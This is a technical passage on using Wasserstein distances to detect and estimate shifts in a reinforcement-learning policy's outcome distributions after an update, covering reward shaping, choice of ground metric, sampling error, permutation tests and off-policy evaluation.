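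Potential-based shaping is a more elaborate change to the reward that also leaves the optimal policies alone. Engineers use it to guide an agent whose real reward arrives rarely. They choose a potential Φ(s) for every state, such as minus the distance to the goal, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out why this is safe. In the discounted sum over an episode, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the total added to the return is

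γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where s₀ is the starting state and s_T the last one. If the potential of every terminal state is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. For a fixed starting state, this is the same constant in every episode of every policy. Both return distributions move by the same amount, and the distance between them doesn't change.

Potential-based shaping can change the W2 distance between step-reward distributions while leaving the difference in returns unchanged. For example, a robot in a corridor starts two cells from its goal and receives −1 per step, without discounting. The old policy walks straight to the goal in two steps. The new policy first takes a step back and then needs three more to reach the goal. The returns are −2 and −4, which are 2 apart, but every step reward is −1 under both policies, so the distance between the step-reward distributions is 0. If we add shaping with minus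 the number of cells to the goal as the potential, the step rewards become 0 and 0 under the old policy and −2, 0, 0 and 0 under the new one. The returns are then 0 and −2, still 2 apart, but the W2 distance between the step-reward distributions rises to 1.

The result for returns depends on several conditions, and ordinary logging can break each of them.

- **Episodes that stop early.** *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) warns that training episodes often stop at a time limit, in a state whose potential isn't zero. In the corridor with a limit of two steps, a robot that walks straight to the goal and one that walks away from it both have a return of −2. After shaping, their returns are 0 and −4. Setting the last potential to zero repairs this, but the paper deliberately leaves it as it is, because the repair gives all episodes that miss the goal the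 same return and so removes the guidance.
- **Random starting states.** Suppose episodes start equally often at a near dock and a far dock. The old policy earns 0 from the near dock and 10 from the far one, and the new policy does the reverse, so the return distributions are identical. With potentials of 0 at the near dock and 10 at the far one, shaping changes the old returns to 0 and 0 and the new ones to 10 and −10. W2 goes from 0 to 10.
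- **Mismatched discounting.** The potentials cancel only if the return uses the same γ as the shaping term. An undiscounted return built from rewards shaped with γ = 0.99 loses 1% of the potential of every intermediate state, which comes to 50 points after 50 states with a potential of 100.
- **Revised potentials.** Bahrpeyma reviews methods that update Φ during training. If Φ(s₀) goes from −2 to −5 between two measurements, an unchanged policy appears to have shifted by 3.

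The simplest precaution is to log the unshaped reward and compute the returns from it.

### Rare events and the choice between W1 and W2

Suppose every episode used to return 100, and after an update a fraction ε of episodes returns 100 − D. Then

W_p = D × ε^(1/p)

This is the total-variation formula again, with ε as the total variation distance. If the old returns were spread out, another coupling may give a smaller distance than moving the affected episodes the whole way, so the formula gives an upper bound.

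With ε = 0.0001 and D = 100, one episode in 10,000 loses everything. W1 is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, and W2 is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

| Change in returns | W1 | W2 |
|---|---|---|
| One episode in 10,000 loses 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Every episode loses 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Every episode loses 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One episode in 100 loses 100 | 1 | 10 |

W1 is 0.01 both for the rare disaster, a loss of 100 in one episode out of 10,000, and for a loss of 0.01 in every episode, which nobody would notice. W2 is 1 for the disaster, a hundred times its value for the small loss, but it is also 1 for a harmless shift of every return by 1. Whatever the order, the disaster has the same distance as a uniform shift of some size. Higher orders put more weight on severity, so the distance for the disaster rises to 10 under W4 and approaches 100, the size of the largest move, as p grows.

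In *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019) interpreted a Wasserstein distance as mass times distance. They used a limit on it to describe how wrong a simulator might be, allowing for frequent small errors and rare large ones. The order of the distance determines how rare a large error must be. A limit of W1 ≤ 1 permits a loss of 100 in 1% of episodes, whereas W2 ≤ 1 permits it in only 0.01%.

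Changing the ground metric can partly substitute for changing the order. For the colliding policy, W1 with "collision" at distance 100 is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals squared W2 with "collision" at distance 10. The substitution is harder on a line, where squared differences violate the triangle inequality (the squared difference from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared differences from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 sum to only 2). Liu and colleagues also tried a Huber cost, which is squared up to a chosen size and linear beyond it. It limits the influence of the largest errors, so it would suit an observer who is more worried about corrupted logs than about disasters.

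W2 is usually the better default for safety because engineers most fear missing a small chance of a severe outcome. Its sensitivity to such outcomes is only useful if the sampled episodes include them. W1 is better when harm simply adds up, as with energy use or repair costs, because ten small losses then matter as much as one loss ten times the size.

Reporting both W1 and W2 takes no extra work and gives more information. In the simple case above, W2²/W1 recovers D and W1²/W2² recovers ε, so W1 = 0.01 and W2 = 1 give D = 100 and ε = 0.0001. For returns in general, at least a fraction W1²/W2² of the quantiles moved, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A ratio near 1 therefore indicates a broad shift. A tiny ratio means that a few quantiles account for most of W2, and the episodes behind them are worth inspecting.

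### Metrics built from features

States, images and trajectories need a metric too. Raw Euclidean distance is the usual starting point, but it can be badly wrong. For example, two robots on opposite sides of a wall may be 20 centimetres apart but a minute's drive from each other. Euclidean distance works even less well for camera images, because a change in lighting alters every pixel, while a small child at the end of a corridor alters very few.

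A feature metric applies a function φ, often a trained neural network, and measures d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖. As with behaviour embeddings, differences that φ discards don't affect the distance. Suppose engineers train φ to predict delivery times from camera images. A puddle of oil that doesn't slow the robot down has no effect on the prediction, so the network may map a clean floor and an oily floor to the same point. An update that makes the robot spread oil across a hospital ward would then give a distance of zero. Zhu and colleagues warn that badly specified features distort the metric, and that even frozen features can become less reliable when the agent starts to visit unfamiliar states, which is likely after a policy change.

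The formula used to compare features also matters. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two feature vectors. If the features are speed and contact force, (1, 1) and (10, 10) are at distance zero, although one might be a gentle nudge and the other a crash. *Target-Aligned Fusion for Decision-Sequence Learning under Dynamics Shift* (2025) compared cosine, Euclidean and squared Euclidean costs for choosing recorded data to train agents for changed physics. With altered gravity, a simulated four-legged robot scored 60.8 with either cosine or squared Euclidean cost, but on one walker task the score was 36.5 with cosine and up to 44.2 with a Euclidean-type cost. The gaps were mostly modest and depended on the task. These are training scores, so they give only indirect evidence about how the costs would rank harmful updates.

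### Travel time

Another option is to call two states close if the agent can get from one to the other quickly. Two states on opposite sides of a wall are then far apart if the path around it is long. Zhu and colleagues describe work by Bobrin and colleagues (2024), who train an embedding φ in which ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖² estimates the average path length between two states.

Because of the square in that expression, using ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ as the ground metric makes squared W2 an average of path lengths. A state 100 steps away then counts a hundred times as much as a state one step away. If path length itself were the metric, it would count ten thousand times as much. An engineer who chose W2 because it emphasizes rare, distant outcomes would unknowingly lose most of that emphasis by using ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖.

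Travel time also depends on direction. A robot can fall down a staircase in one time step and may never get back up. Any distance between embedded points is symmetric, so it cannot match both times. Using the shorter time puts the top and bottom of the stairs right next to each other. Using the longer time keeps them far apart, but the distance is infinite when one of the journeys is impossible, so the observer needs to cap it.

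### Bisimulation

A bisimulation metric defines closeness by consequences: two states are close if their rewards are close and the states that follow them are close. For a fixed policy, with r(s) as the expected reward in state s and P_s as the distribution of the next state, a standard form is

d(s, t) = |r(s) − r(t)| + γ W1(P_s, P_t)

The W1 on the right uses d itself as its ground metric, so the definition is recursive. One can compute d by setting all distances to zero and applying the formula repeatedly until the values settle, which they do because γ is below 1. If one state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever and another always gives 0, their distance is 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 100 for γ = 0.99. Two rooms with different wallpaper but the same rewards and the same futures have distance zero. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*,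 value this property because it makes an agent's internal representation ignore distractions.

For monitoring, the same property is a risk, because the metric separates states only by their current and future rewards. If the reward ignores plant pots, and broken pots don't affect later driving, then a state with three broken pots and a state with none are at distance zero. Adding the metric therefore doesn't help an observer catch this harm, which the return misses too. The distances also depend on the policy used to compute them. If a careful reference policy never steps into an open stairwell, the cell beside it may have the same rewards and futures as any other cell in the corridor, even though that cell is far more dangerous under a careless new policy.

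Learning the metric from data is also difficult when rewards are rare. If none of the recorded steps has a reward, a distance of zero between all states satisfies the formula. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) addresses this collapse by replacing the observed reward difference with the difference between a model's predictions. It proves that distances in the unrewarded region then stay above zero on average, assuming the predictions contain some random error. However, a distance that comes from prediction error need not reflect danger. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong found a related instability, in which the size of the learned representation depends erratically on a sparse reward. Their remedies include limiting that size and having the agent generate extra rewards for itself.

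The formula also fixes how much rewards count relative to futures. In the example, replacing the γ in front of W1 with 0.5 shrinks the distance from 100 to 2. In *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise such preset weights because the right balance varies between tasks and over the course of training. They let the coefficient adapt, and report good results on two sets of simulated control tasks. An adaptive coefficient makes sense while an agent is learning, but an observer comparing January's policy with June's would have to freeze it to use the same metric in both months.

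### Learning the metric, and the objection to setting it by hand

The severity metric depends on the number 10, which an engineer made up, and a different number might change whether the same update passes. Several recent methods are designed to derive the ground metric from data instead.

Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, learn it from known movements. They start from a few pairs of points (x̃, ỹ) where x̃ is known to have moved to ỹ, and add up the matrices (x̃ − ỹ)(x̃ − ỹ)ᵀ, with a weight for each pair, to get a matrix Σ that records the usual directions of movement. The new metric is

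d(x, y) = √((x − y)ᵀ (I + ηΣ)⁻¹ (x − y))

where I is the identity matrix and η ≥ 0 sets the strength. At η = 0 this is Euclidean distance. As η grows, movement in the usual directions gets cheaper, while movement at right angles to all of them keeps its full cost. If ηΣ has the value 99 along one direction, distances in that direction shrink to a tenth.

One experiment matched hourly air-quality readings to the readings an hour later. The average matching error was 0.44 with Euclidean costs, and five known pairs reduced it to 0.20. In another experiment, the routes of four tracked birds changed an implausible east–west matching of migrating birds into a mostly north–south one. The pairs must be correct, however. On a synthetic task where two crescents of points rotate by 30 degrees, the error was 0.34 with Euclidean costs and 0.09 with 40 correct pairs and a nonlinear version of the metric,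 but scrambling the pairs raised it to 0.88.

An engineer could get such pairs by running successive versions of a policy from the same starting states. The metric would then discount the kinds of change that past updates usually caused, which might reduce false alarms. But if each of the last ten updates made the robot drive a little faster, the metric would also discount further increases in speed. Naumann and colleagues tested how well their metric recovers true matchings, which is a different goal from making the distance grow with harm.

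*An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) describes how to infer the costs that would make an observed matching optimal, a calculation that is well behaved when the unknown parameters enter the cost linearly. Episodes from an old and a new policy have no observed matching, so someone would have to supply one. *Optimal Transport under Group Fairness Constraints* (2026) instead describes how to learn a cost whose optimal matching treats groups more fairly. People can inspect the learned matrix to see which features it emphasises and reuse it on new data, but the researchers had to choose the fairness criterion first.

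All of these methods still depend on the engineer's judgement, but at a different step. In the method of Naumann and colleagues, the engineer chooses the pairs, the strength η and the form of the metric. The four birds, for instance, were chosen by hand. Liu and colleagues also learned their severity costs in a driving simulator instead of setting them by hand, but those costs then depended on the judgement behind the simulator's reward rule. Using the equal-distance metric is also a judgement, because it means counting a collision as no worse than a late parcel.

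No ground metric is neutral, but some are better than others. When distances are set by hand, colleagues can read them, dispute them and see how changing them affects the result. Suppose "on time" and "late" are 1 apart, and "collision" is a distance D from both. Compare an update that makes another 10% of deliveries late with one that causes collisions in 0.1% of episodes. W2 is √0.1, or 0.32, for the first and D × √0.001, or 0.032 × D, for the second, so the collisions count as the larger change whenever D is above 10. Engineers who set D at 20 and at 500 agree on that ranking. If one of them sets it at 5, they disagree about safety and should settle that before they measure the next update.

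## Estimating the distance from a limited number of episodes

Engineers cannot observe outcome distributions directly, so they estimate the outcome shift as the W2 distance between the outcomes in a batch of episodes from the old policy and those in a batch from the new one. With few episodes, this estimate can be well above zero even if the policy has not changed, and it can be exactly zero even if an update has introduced a rare catastrophe.

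### Sorting and pairing the returns

When the outcome is a single number, engineers estimate the distance by running each policy for n independent episodes in the same environment. They sort each policy's outcomes, pair them by rank, and take the square root of the average squared difference within pairs.

Pairing old and new returns by rank is optimal because crossing two pairs increases the sum of squared differences. If two old returns satisfy x₁ < x₂ and two new returns satisfy y₁ < y₂, pairing x₁ with y₂ and x₂ with y₁ instead of by rank adds 2(x₂ − x₁)(y₂ − y₁) to the sum. *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests* (Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi, 2015) uses a similar argument for every order of the distance from 1 upwards.

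If the batches differ in size, some returns have to be split. Suppose the old returns are 4 and 10 and the new ones are 4, 7 and 10. Each old return carries half of the probability and each new return a third. The lowest third pairs 4 with 4, and the highest third pairs 10 with 10. In the middle third, half of the new 7 pairs with the old 4 and half with the old 10. Both gaps are 3, so squared W2 is 9 × 1/3 = 3 and W2 is about 1.7.

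Sorting is also fast. *Orthogonal Estimation of Wasserstein Distances* (Rowland, Hron and colleagues, 2019) gives a running time of order M log M for M episodes per policy. When each outcome has several dimensions, the best matching algorithms it cites take time of order M^(5/2) log M, which for 10,000 episodes is about a million times larger.

### Why an unchanged policy gives a positive distance

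A policy that succeeds in half of its episodes might have 53 successes in one batch of 100 episodes and 48 in another. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, sorting and pairing the outcomes gives five pairs that differ by 1, so squared W2 is 0.05 even though both batches come from the same policy. For outcomes of 0 and 1, squared W2 equals the absolute difference between the two success rates.

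Each success rate has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.071. If the difference is approximately normal, its average absolute value is 0.071 × √(2/π), or about 0.056. This is also the mean squared W2 distance, so the root-mean-square W2 is √0.056, or about 0.24, although the true distance is zero. Errors in opposite directions don't cancel because a distance has no sign. The estimate is zero only if both batches have the same number of successes, which happens about 6% of the time.

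The estimate of squared W2 has this upward bias for other outcomes too. If we drew every possible pair of batches, found the optimal coupling for each pair, and averaged these couplings, we would get a coupling of the two true distributions, because batches reproduce their distribution on average. The mean squared distance between paired outcomes under this coupling is the average estimate of squared W2. The true squared W2 is the smallest such mean over all couplings of the true distributions, so it can't be larger than the average estimate.

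The bias is usually worst when nothing has changed. If both policies have a success rate of 0.5, the true squared W2 is 0, but the average estimate from 100 episodes per policy is about 0.056. If an update lowers the success rate from 0.5 to 0.4, the true value is 0.1 and the average estimate is about 0.105. Subtracting 0.056 from that estimate would leave 0.049, about half the true value, so the 0.056 is better used as a baseline for comparison. Engineers can estimate this baseline for any outcome by running the old policy twice and computing the squared W2 between the two batches.

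### How quickly the error shrinks

*On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure* (Fournier and Guillin, 2013) bounds the distance between a batch of n outcomes and the distribution it came from. For bounded outcomes with up to three dimensions, the average squared W2 is at most a constant times n^(−1/2), so W2 shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4). The success-or-failure example shrinks at exactly this rate, so halving the distance takes 16 times as many episodes.

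W2 between two batches from the same policy shrinks faster when the returns have no gaps. Ramdas and colleagues show that squared W2 shrinks like 1/n if the returns fill an interval and their density stays above some positive level. For returns spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average squared W2 is 1/(3(n + 1)). The table gives the root-mean-square W2 between two batches from the same policy.

| Episodes per batch | Returns of 0 or 1 | Returns spread evenly from 0 to 1 |
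|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.057 |
| 10,000 | 0.075 | 0.0058 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.024 | 0.00058 |

Fournier and Guillin prove that any distribution with two separated regions has the slow rate. By chance, each batch has slightly too many outcomes in one region, and the coupling must move the surplus across the gap. Safety data often have this form, with ordinary returns in one cluster and crashes in another. Suppose 99% of episodes return 100 and 1% crash and return 0. Two batches of 1,000 episodes from an unchanged policy have a root-mean-square W2 of about 6. An update that doubles the crash rate has a true W2 of 10, which is hard to distinguish from this sampling noise.

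With more than four dimensions, the error in W2 can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/d), where d is the number of dimensions. Fournier and Guillin explain this using outcomes spread evenly over a cube. If the cube is divided into about n small cubes, each with a side proportional to n^(−1/d), a batch of n outcomes often leaves half of them empty. Much of the probability in each empty cube then has to move a distance comparable to the cube's side. If each episode is recorded as ten numbers, halving the error can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many episodes. The error can shrink much faster when the outcomes occupy only a thin part of the space.

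These rates leave the constants unspecified, so they can't be used to calculate how many episodes are needed. *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) later gave explicit bounds. The estimate can converge even more slowly when outcomes are unbounded, such as repair costs, because a batch of episodes can easily miss the few very large bills that account for much of the distance.

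### Testing whether the policy changed

A test needs a threshold that an unchanged policy would rarely exceed. Ramdas and colleagues show that for W2 this threshold depends on the shape of the return distribution, which nobody knows, so no general table of thresholds exists. A permutation test gets one from the data:

1. Compute W2 between the old and new batches.
2. Pool all the episodes, shuffle them, and split them into two groups of the original sizes.
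3. Compute W2 between the two groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 999.
5. Count the shuffles whose distance is at least as large as the original one, add 1, and divide by 1,000.

The result is the p-value. If the update changed nothing and the episodes are independent, the real labels are as likely as any shuffled ones, so a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time. *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* (2025) points out that this guarantee holds for any number of episodes, whereas tests based on optimal transport often lack such a guarantee for finite samples.

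A single bad episode gives the permutation test little evidence of a change. In the earlier walking robot example, the four returns went from 10, 10, 10 and 10 to 10, 10, 10 and 2. W2 is 4, but every shuffle puts the 2 in one group or the other and gives 4 again, so the p-value is 1. With 100 episodes per policy and otherwise equal returns, the p-value is about 0.06 if the new policy fails five times and the old one never fails, and about 0.03 if the new policy fails six times.

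Ramdas and colleagues also construct a test that needs no shuffling when returns are continuous. It replaces each old return with the fraction of new returns below it, which makes the threshold the same for every return distribution. But these fractions depend only on ranks, so they stay the same if the worst return falls from 9 to −1000. This version therefore ignores the size of a loss, as KL does.

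Another shortcut is to assume that returns follow a normal distribution, as *Two-sample test with Wasserstein distance on Gaussian samples* (2026) does. This assumption is poor when some episodes end in crashes. The paper also notes that a Wasserstein statistic responds to both the mean and the variance, so it is less sensitive to a change in just one of them than a statistic designed to detect that change. An ordinary test of means is therefore better for an engineer who cares only about a small drop in average return.

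### Putting an interval around the estimate

Engineers can use a bootstrap to estimate the size of the shift, which the p-value doesn't give. They draw n returns with replacement from the old batch and n from the new batch, compute W2, and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate interval for the distance.

The bootstrap is reasonable when the shift is large compared with the noise, but it is misleading when the shift is near zero. If two batches of 100 both contain exactly 50 successes, the estimated distance is zero, yet the resampled values of squared W2 average about 0.056. Resampling adds new noise to any noise already in the original estimate. It is safer to run the permutation test first and use the bootstrap only to describe a change that the test has detected.

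### When episodes or steps are not independent

Steps from the same episode are usually related. For example, the policy from earlier has 100 step rewards per episode, which are all ones in half of its episodes and all zeros in the other half. A batch of 100 episodes therefore contains 10,000 step rewards but only 100 independent results. If an engineer compares this policy with itself by shuffling individual steps, the test falsely reports a change more than 80% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Shuffling whole episodes restores the 5% rate.

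Episodes can also depend on one another. Deliveries on the same day share the weather and the crowds, and an agent with memory may carry information from one delivery to the next. Engineers should then shuffle or resample whole days. Three days under each policy allow only 20 ways to assign the labels, and swapping "old" with "new" doesn't change the distance, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/20 = 0.1, however many deliveries the robot makes. If the old policy ran in January and the new one in June, no amount of shuffling separates the update from the season. Alternating the policies from day to day would. (Repeating the test throughout a deployment adds false alarms of its own.)

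The estimate still converges when steps are dependent, provided the influence of past steps fades over time. Fournier and Guillin extend their bounds to certain Markov chains, and *On the mean speed of convergence of empirical and occupation measures* (2011) also gives bounds for certain Markov chains. These results bound the error, but they don't make it valid to shuffle dependent steps.

### Approximations for several dimensions

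If each outcome consists of two or more numbers, there is no single order to sort by. A sliced distance avoids this problem by comparing outcomes along one direction at a time. In the procedure Rowland and colleagues describe, one chooses a random direction, projects every outcome onto it, sorts the projections, and computes the one-dimensional squared W2. The sliced distance is the square root of the average of these squared distances over many directions.

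The delivery robot described earlier switched from breaking pots on its 60-point trips to breaking them on its 100-point trips, which gave a W2 of 3 between the distributions of (return, pots broken) pairs. The sliced distance for the same change is about 2.05. It is above zero because projecting onto a slanted direction combines return and pots broken into one number, and the switch changes how that number is distributed.

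The sliced distance is never larger than W2, because projecting two points can't move them further apart. It can be much smaller. If an update moves every outcome by the same amount in one direction, the sliced distance is W2/√d, which is a tenth of W2 in 100 dimensions. A threshold chosen for one distance therefore can't be used for the other. *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein* avoids this problem by also computing the sliced distance for the shuffled data.

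Rowland and colleagues also propose a projected distance, which forms pairs by their order along a random direction, then measures each pair in the original space. Since this is a valid coupling, the projected distance is never smaller than W2. In the robot's case it is about 9.2, because about 5% of directions pair trips with different returns. The bounds are tighter if the observer uses the best direction instead of averaging over directions. The largest one-dimensional W2 in any direction is about 2.99, and the smallest distance from any direction's pairing is 3, so W2 must lie between them.

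Smoothing the coupling is another way to save time. Ramdas and colleagues describe a method by Cuturi, who in 2013 added a bonus for entropy, which is highest when the coupling spreads probability over many pairs. In one common form, the observer minimises

average of d(X, Y)² − τ × entropy of the coupling

where τ sets the amount of smoothing. Sinkhorn's algorithm solves this by rescaling the rows and columns of a table in turn until their totals match the two batches. It works with any ground metric and runs well on parallel hardware, but the table has an entry for every pair of episodes, which is 100 million entries for 10,000 episodes per policy.

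Smoothing adds a bias. Suppose we compare a policy with itself, and its outcomes are 0 and 1 with equal probability. The exact coupling moves nothing. With τ = 1, the smoothed coupling moves about 27% of the probability between 0 and 1, and the square root of its transport cost is 0.52. With τ = 0.2, the square root falls to 0.08. The usual correction subtracts half of each batch's smoothed cost against itself, which makes the result zero for identical batches. Many papers use the name "Sinkhorn divergence" only for this corrected quantity, but Ramdas and colleagues use it for the uncorrected one.

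The corrected version still depends on τ. As τ grows, the coupling approaches independent pairing, and the corrected cost with squared distances approaches (μ − μ′)², the squared difference in means. For the returns 2, 10, 10, 10 and 6, 6, 6, 14, which have equal means, this cost falls from 16 towards 0. Too much smoothing therefore reduces W2 to the comparison of averages it was meant to improve on. Zhu and colleagues list a badly scaled entropy term among the choices that can make a method fail. Halving τ and seeing whether the answer changes is a sensible check.

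### Harms too rare to appear in the batch

In the earlier case, every episode returns 100 until an update makes one in 10,000 return 0, so the true W2 is 1. A batch of 1,000 new episodes contains no zeros with probability 0.9999^1000, or about 0.90, and the estimate is then exactly 0. If the batch contains one zero, the observed frequency is ten times too high and the estimate is 3.2. More zeros raise it further, so no batch of this size can give an estimate close to 1.

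Engineers need about 30,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster, because the chance of seeing none in n episodes, 0.9999^n, must be at most 0.05. That is still too few to attribute disasters to the update, because the permutation test requires about six under the new policy and none under the old. A 95% chance of at least six takes about 105,000 episodes per policy.

If n episodes contain no disaster, the probability of a disaster is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. After 1,000 such episodes, the probability could still be 0.3%, and a loss of 100 at that rate would contribute 100 × √0.003, or about 5.5, to W2. Engineers can report that number next to the estimate so that readers don't take a distance of zero as proof of safety.

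Choosing the conditions can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed, but only for dangers that somebody has thought of. If the robot crashes only on wet floors, which occur in 1% of episodes, and crashes in 1% of those, then about 300 episodes on wet floors give a 95% chance of seeing a crash. The engineers then give these episodes a total weight of 1% when they compute W2.

### Pairing episodes by random seed

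In a simulator, engineers can run both policies from the same random seed, so that each pair of episodes has the same starting state and the same random events. The expected squared difference between paired returns is an upper bound on squared W2, because pairing by seed is only one possible coupling and another may give a smaller expected squared difference. Averaging the squared differences across pairs and taking the root therefore estimates an upper bound on W2, not necessarily W2 itself.

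The bound can be very loose. Suppose the environment tosses a fair coin, the old policy always bets heads, and the new one always bets tails. A correct bet returns 1 and a wrong one returns 0. Under the same seed, one policy wins exactly when the other loses, so the paired distance is 1. But both policies win half the time, so their return distributions are identical and W2 is 0.

Paired runs that share a seed can also stop having the same random events. If the new policy draws one extra random number at the start, every later event may differ, and the runs become almost independent. If returns are 0 or 1 with equal probability, the paired distance is then about 0.71 even when the policies behave the same way.

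With seed pairing, every paired difference is zero if the policy hasn't changed and the simulator reproduces each run exactly, whereas two independent batches of 100 episodes gave a typical distance of 0.24. A small paired distance is good evidence of a small shift, apart from events too rare to appear, but a large one doesn't show whether the shift is large or small. Engineers can still sort the two lists and estimate W2 in the usual way. A valid permutation test swaps the labels within each pair instead of shuffling all the episodes together, because the two runs in a pair aren't independent.

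### Estimating the shift from the old policy's logs

Sometimes engineers want to assess how dangerous a new policy is before they run it. They may then try to estimate its returns from episodes that the old policy has already produced, which is called off-policy evaluation. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) does this for the whole return distribution, not only its mean.

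Their method, UnO, reweights the logged episodes. An episode's weight is the product, over all its steps, of the new policy's probability for the logged action divided by the old policy's probability:

w = Π π_new(a | o)/π_old(a | o)

where o is the observation. The probabilities of the environment's own random events are the same under both policies, so they cancel and nobody needs a model of the environment. To estimate the probability of a return of at most x, the method adds up the weights of the logged episodes with such returns and divides by the number of episodes.

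Suppose the old policy takes a corridor with probability 0.8 and a shortcut with probability 0.2, and the new policy takes each with probability 0.5. The log contains 80 corridor trips and 20 shortcut trips. The corridor trips all returned 10. Of the shortcut trips, 18 returned 20 each, and two crashed and returned −50 each. Each corridor trip gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each shortcut trip gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

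| Return | Share under the old policy | Estimated share under the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.45 |

Matching quantiles moves 3% of the probability from 10 to −50 and 27% from 10 to 20. Squared W2 is 0.03 × 3600 + 0.27 × 100 = 135, so W2 is about 11.6. Two logged crashes account for 108 of the 135, so the estimate is fragile.

Long episodes make the weights unstable. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new one uses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The average squared weight is 1.04 after one step, but 1.04^100, or about 50, after 100 steps. As a rule of thumb, 1,000 logged episodes then give about as much precision as 20 episodes collected under the new policy. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the variance grows exponentially with episode length.

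They therefore add confidence bounds. They compute an interval for the probability of a return below each of several chosen values, and join the intervals into a band that contains the whole distribution with, say, 95% probability. The most extreme distributions inside the band give bounds on any quantity of interest. They tested the mean, variance, quantiles and CVaR in a simulator of diabetes treatment, a recommender system and a grid world. The bounds on variance and CVaR, which depend on the tails, took more data to tighten than those on the median. A bootstrap gave much tighter intervals but no guarantee. They did not test a Wasserstein distance, though the same band would bound W2 between a known old distribution and the new one.

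Later methods avoid multiplying weights over a whole episode. *Distributional Offline Policy Evaluation with Predictive Error Guarantees* (Wu, Uehara and Sun, 2023) works backwards from the last step. For each logged step, the method draws the next action from the new policy, draws the rest of the return from the model fitted for the following step, and adds the logged reward. It then fits a model to these totals and moves one step back. The method can combine parts of different episodes, so no complete logged episode has to resemble one the new policy would produce. *Distributional Off-policy Evaluation with Bellman Residual Minimization* (Hong, Qi and Wong, 2024) instead searches for return distributions that are consistent from one step to the next, and also bounds the error for finite data.

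Fitting such models by minimising a Wasserstein distance to each logged result gives the wrong distribution. For example, if the true return is 0 or 1 with equal probability, predicting a return of 0.5 with certainty gives the lowest average squared W2 to the observed results, even though that return never occurs. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in *A Principled Path to Fitted Distributional Evaluation* and identify a family of losses whose average is lowest at the true distribution. Many of these losses also handle several outcomes at once.

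Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*, train a neural network that takes a quantile level as input and returns the matching quantile. They measure its error in Wasserstein distance and report that, under their assumptions, estimating the whole distribution takes no more data than conventional methods need to estimate the mean. This result covers the overall error, so estimates of the tails can still be poor. *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an estimated quantile is more uncertain where returns are sparse, as they are near the best outcomes and near the worst, which matter most to a safety engineer.

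None of these methods can estimate the effect of an action the old policy never took. Suppose the new policy uses a service lift in 10% of episodes and the old one never did. The weights then average about 0.9, because 10% of the new distribution is missing from the log. If returns can range over 100 points, the missing part could add as much as 100 × √0.1, or about 32, to W2. Many deployed policies always take the same action in a given situation, so almost any update to one introduces actions that the log doesn't cover.

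With UnO, engineers can detect the gap by checking how much probability the new policy gives to actions with no logged examples. A fitted neural network is more dangerous because it produces a return distribution for the lift just as it does for the corridor. Wu and colleagues state that off-policy learning requires data covering the new policy's actions. To find out what happens in the lift, engineers have to send the robot there, first in a simulator and then under supervision.

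## Predicting the outcome shift from the size of a parameter change

Before engineers send the robot into the lift, they already know how far its new parameters are from the old ones. A guarantee based on that distance would have the form

W2(P_θ, P_θ′) ≤ K ‖θ − θ′‖

where ‖θ − θ′‖ is the straight-line length of the parameter change and K is a finite number, the sensitivity. With K = 50, a parameter change of length 0.01 could shift the returns by at most 0.5. Whether a finite K exists depends on the policy, the environment and the recorded outcome, and for W2 it often doesn't.

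A large parameter change may have no effect, so no similar guarantee holds in the other direction. Many networks use units that pass positive inputs through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If all the weights and biases that feed a layer of these units are doubled, and the weights that lead out of it are halved, the network's outputs stay the same.

### How a small change in action grows

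Suppose the old and new policies start a robot in the same state, and in any given state their actions differ by at most 0.01. Suppose also that changing an action moves the next state by at most the same amount. After one step, the two robots are at most 0.01 apart. From then on, each step carries over the existing gap and adds up to another 0.01. If e_t is the largest possible gap after t steps, and a step multiplies an existing gap by at most κ, then

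e_{t+1} ≤ κ e_t + 0.01

Starting from zero and adding up the terms gives

e_t ≤ 0.01 × (1 + κ + κ² + … + κ^(t−1)) = 0.01 × (κ^t − 1)/(κ − 1)

where the last expression requires κ ≠ 1.

| Factor κ per step | Bound after 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 19 million |

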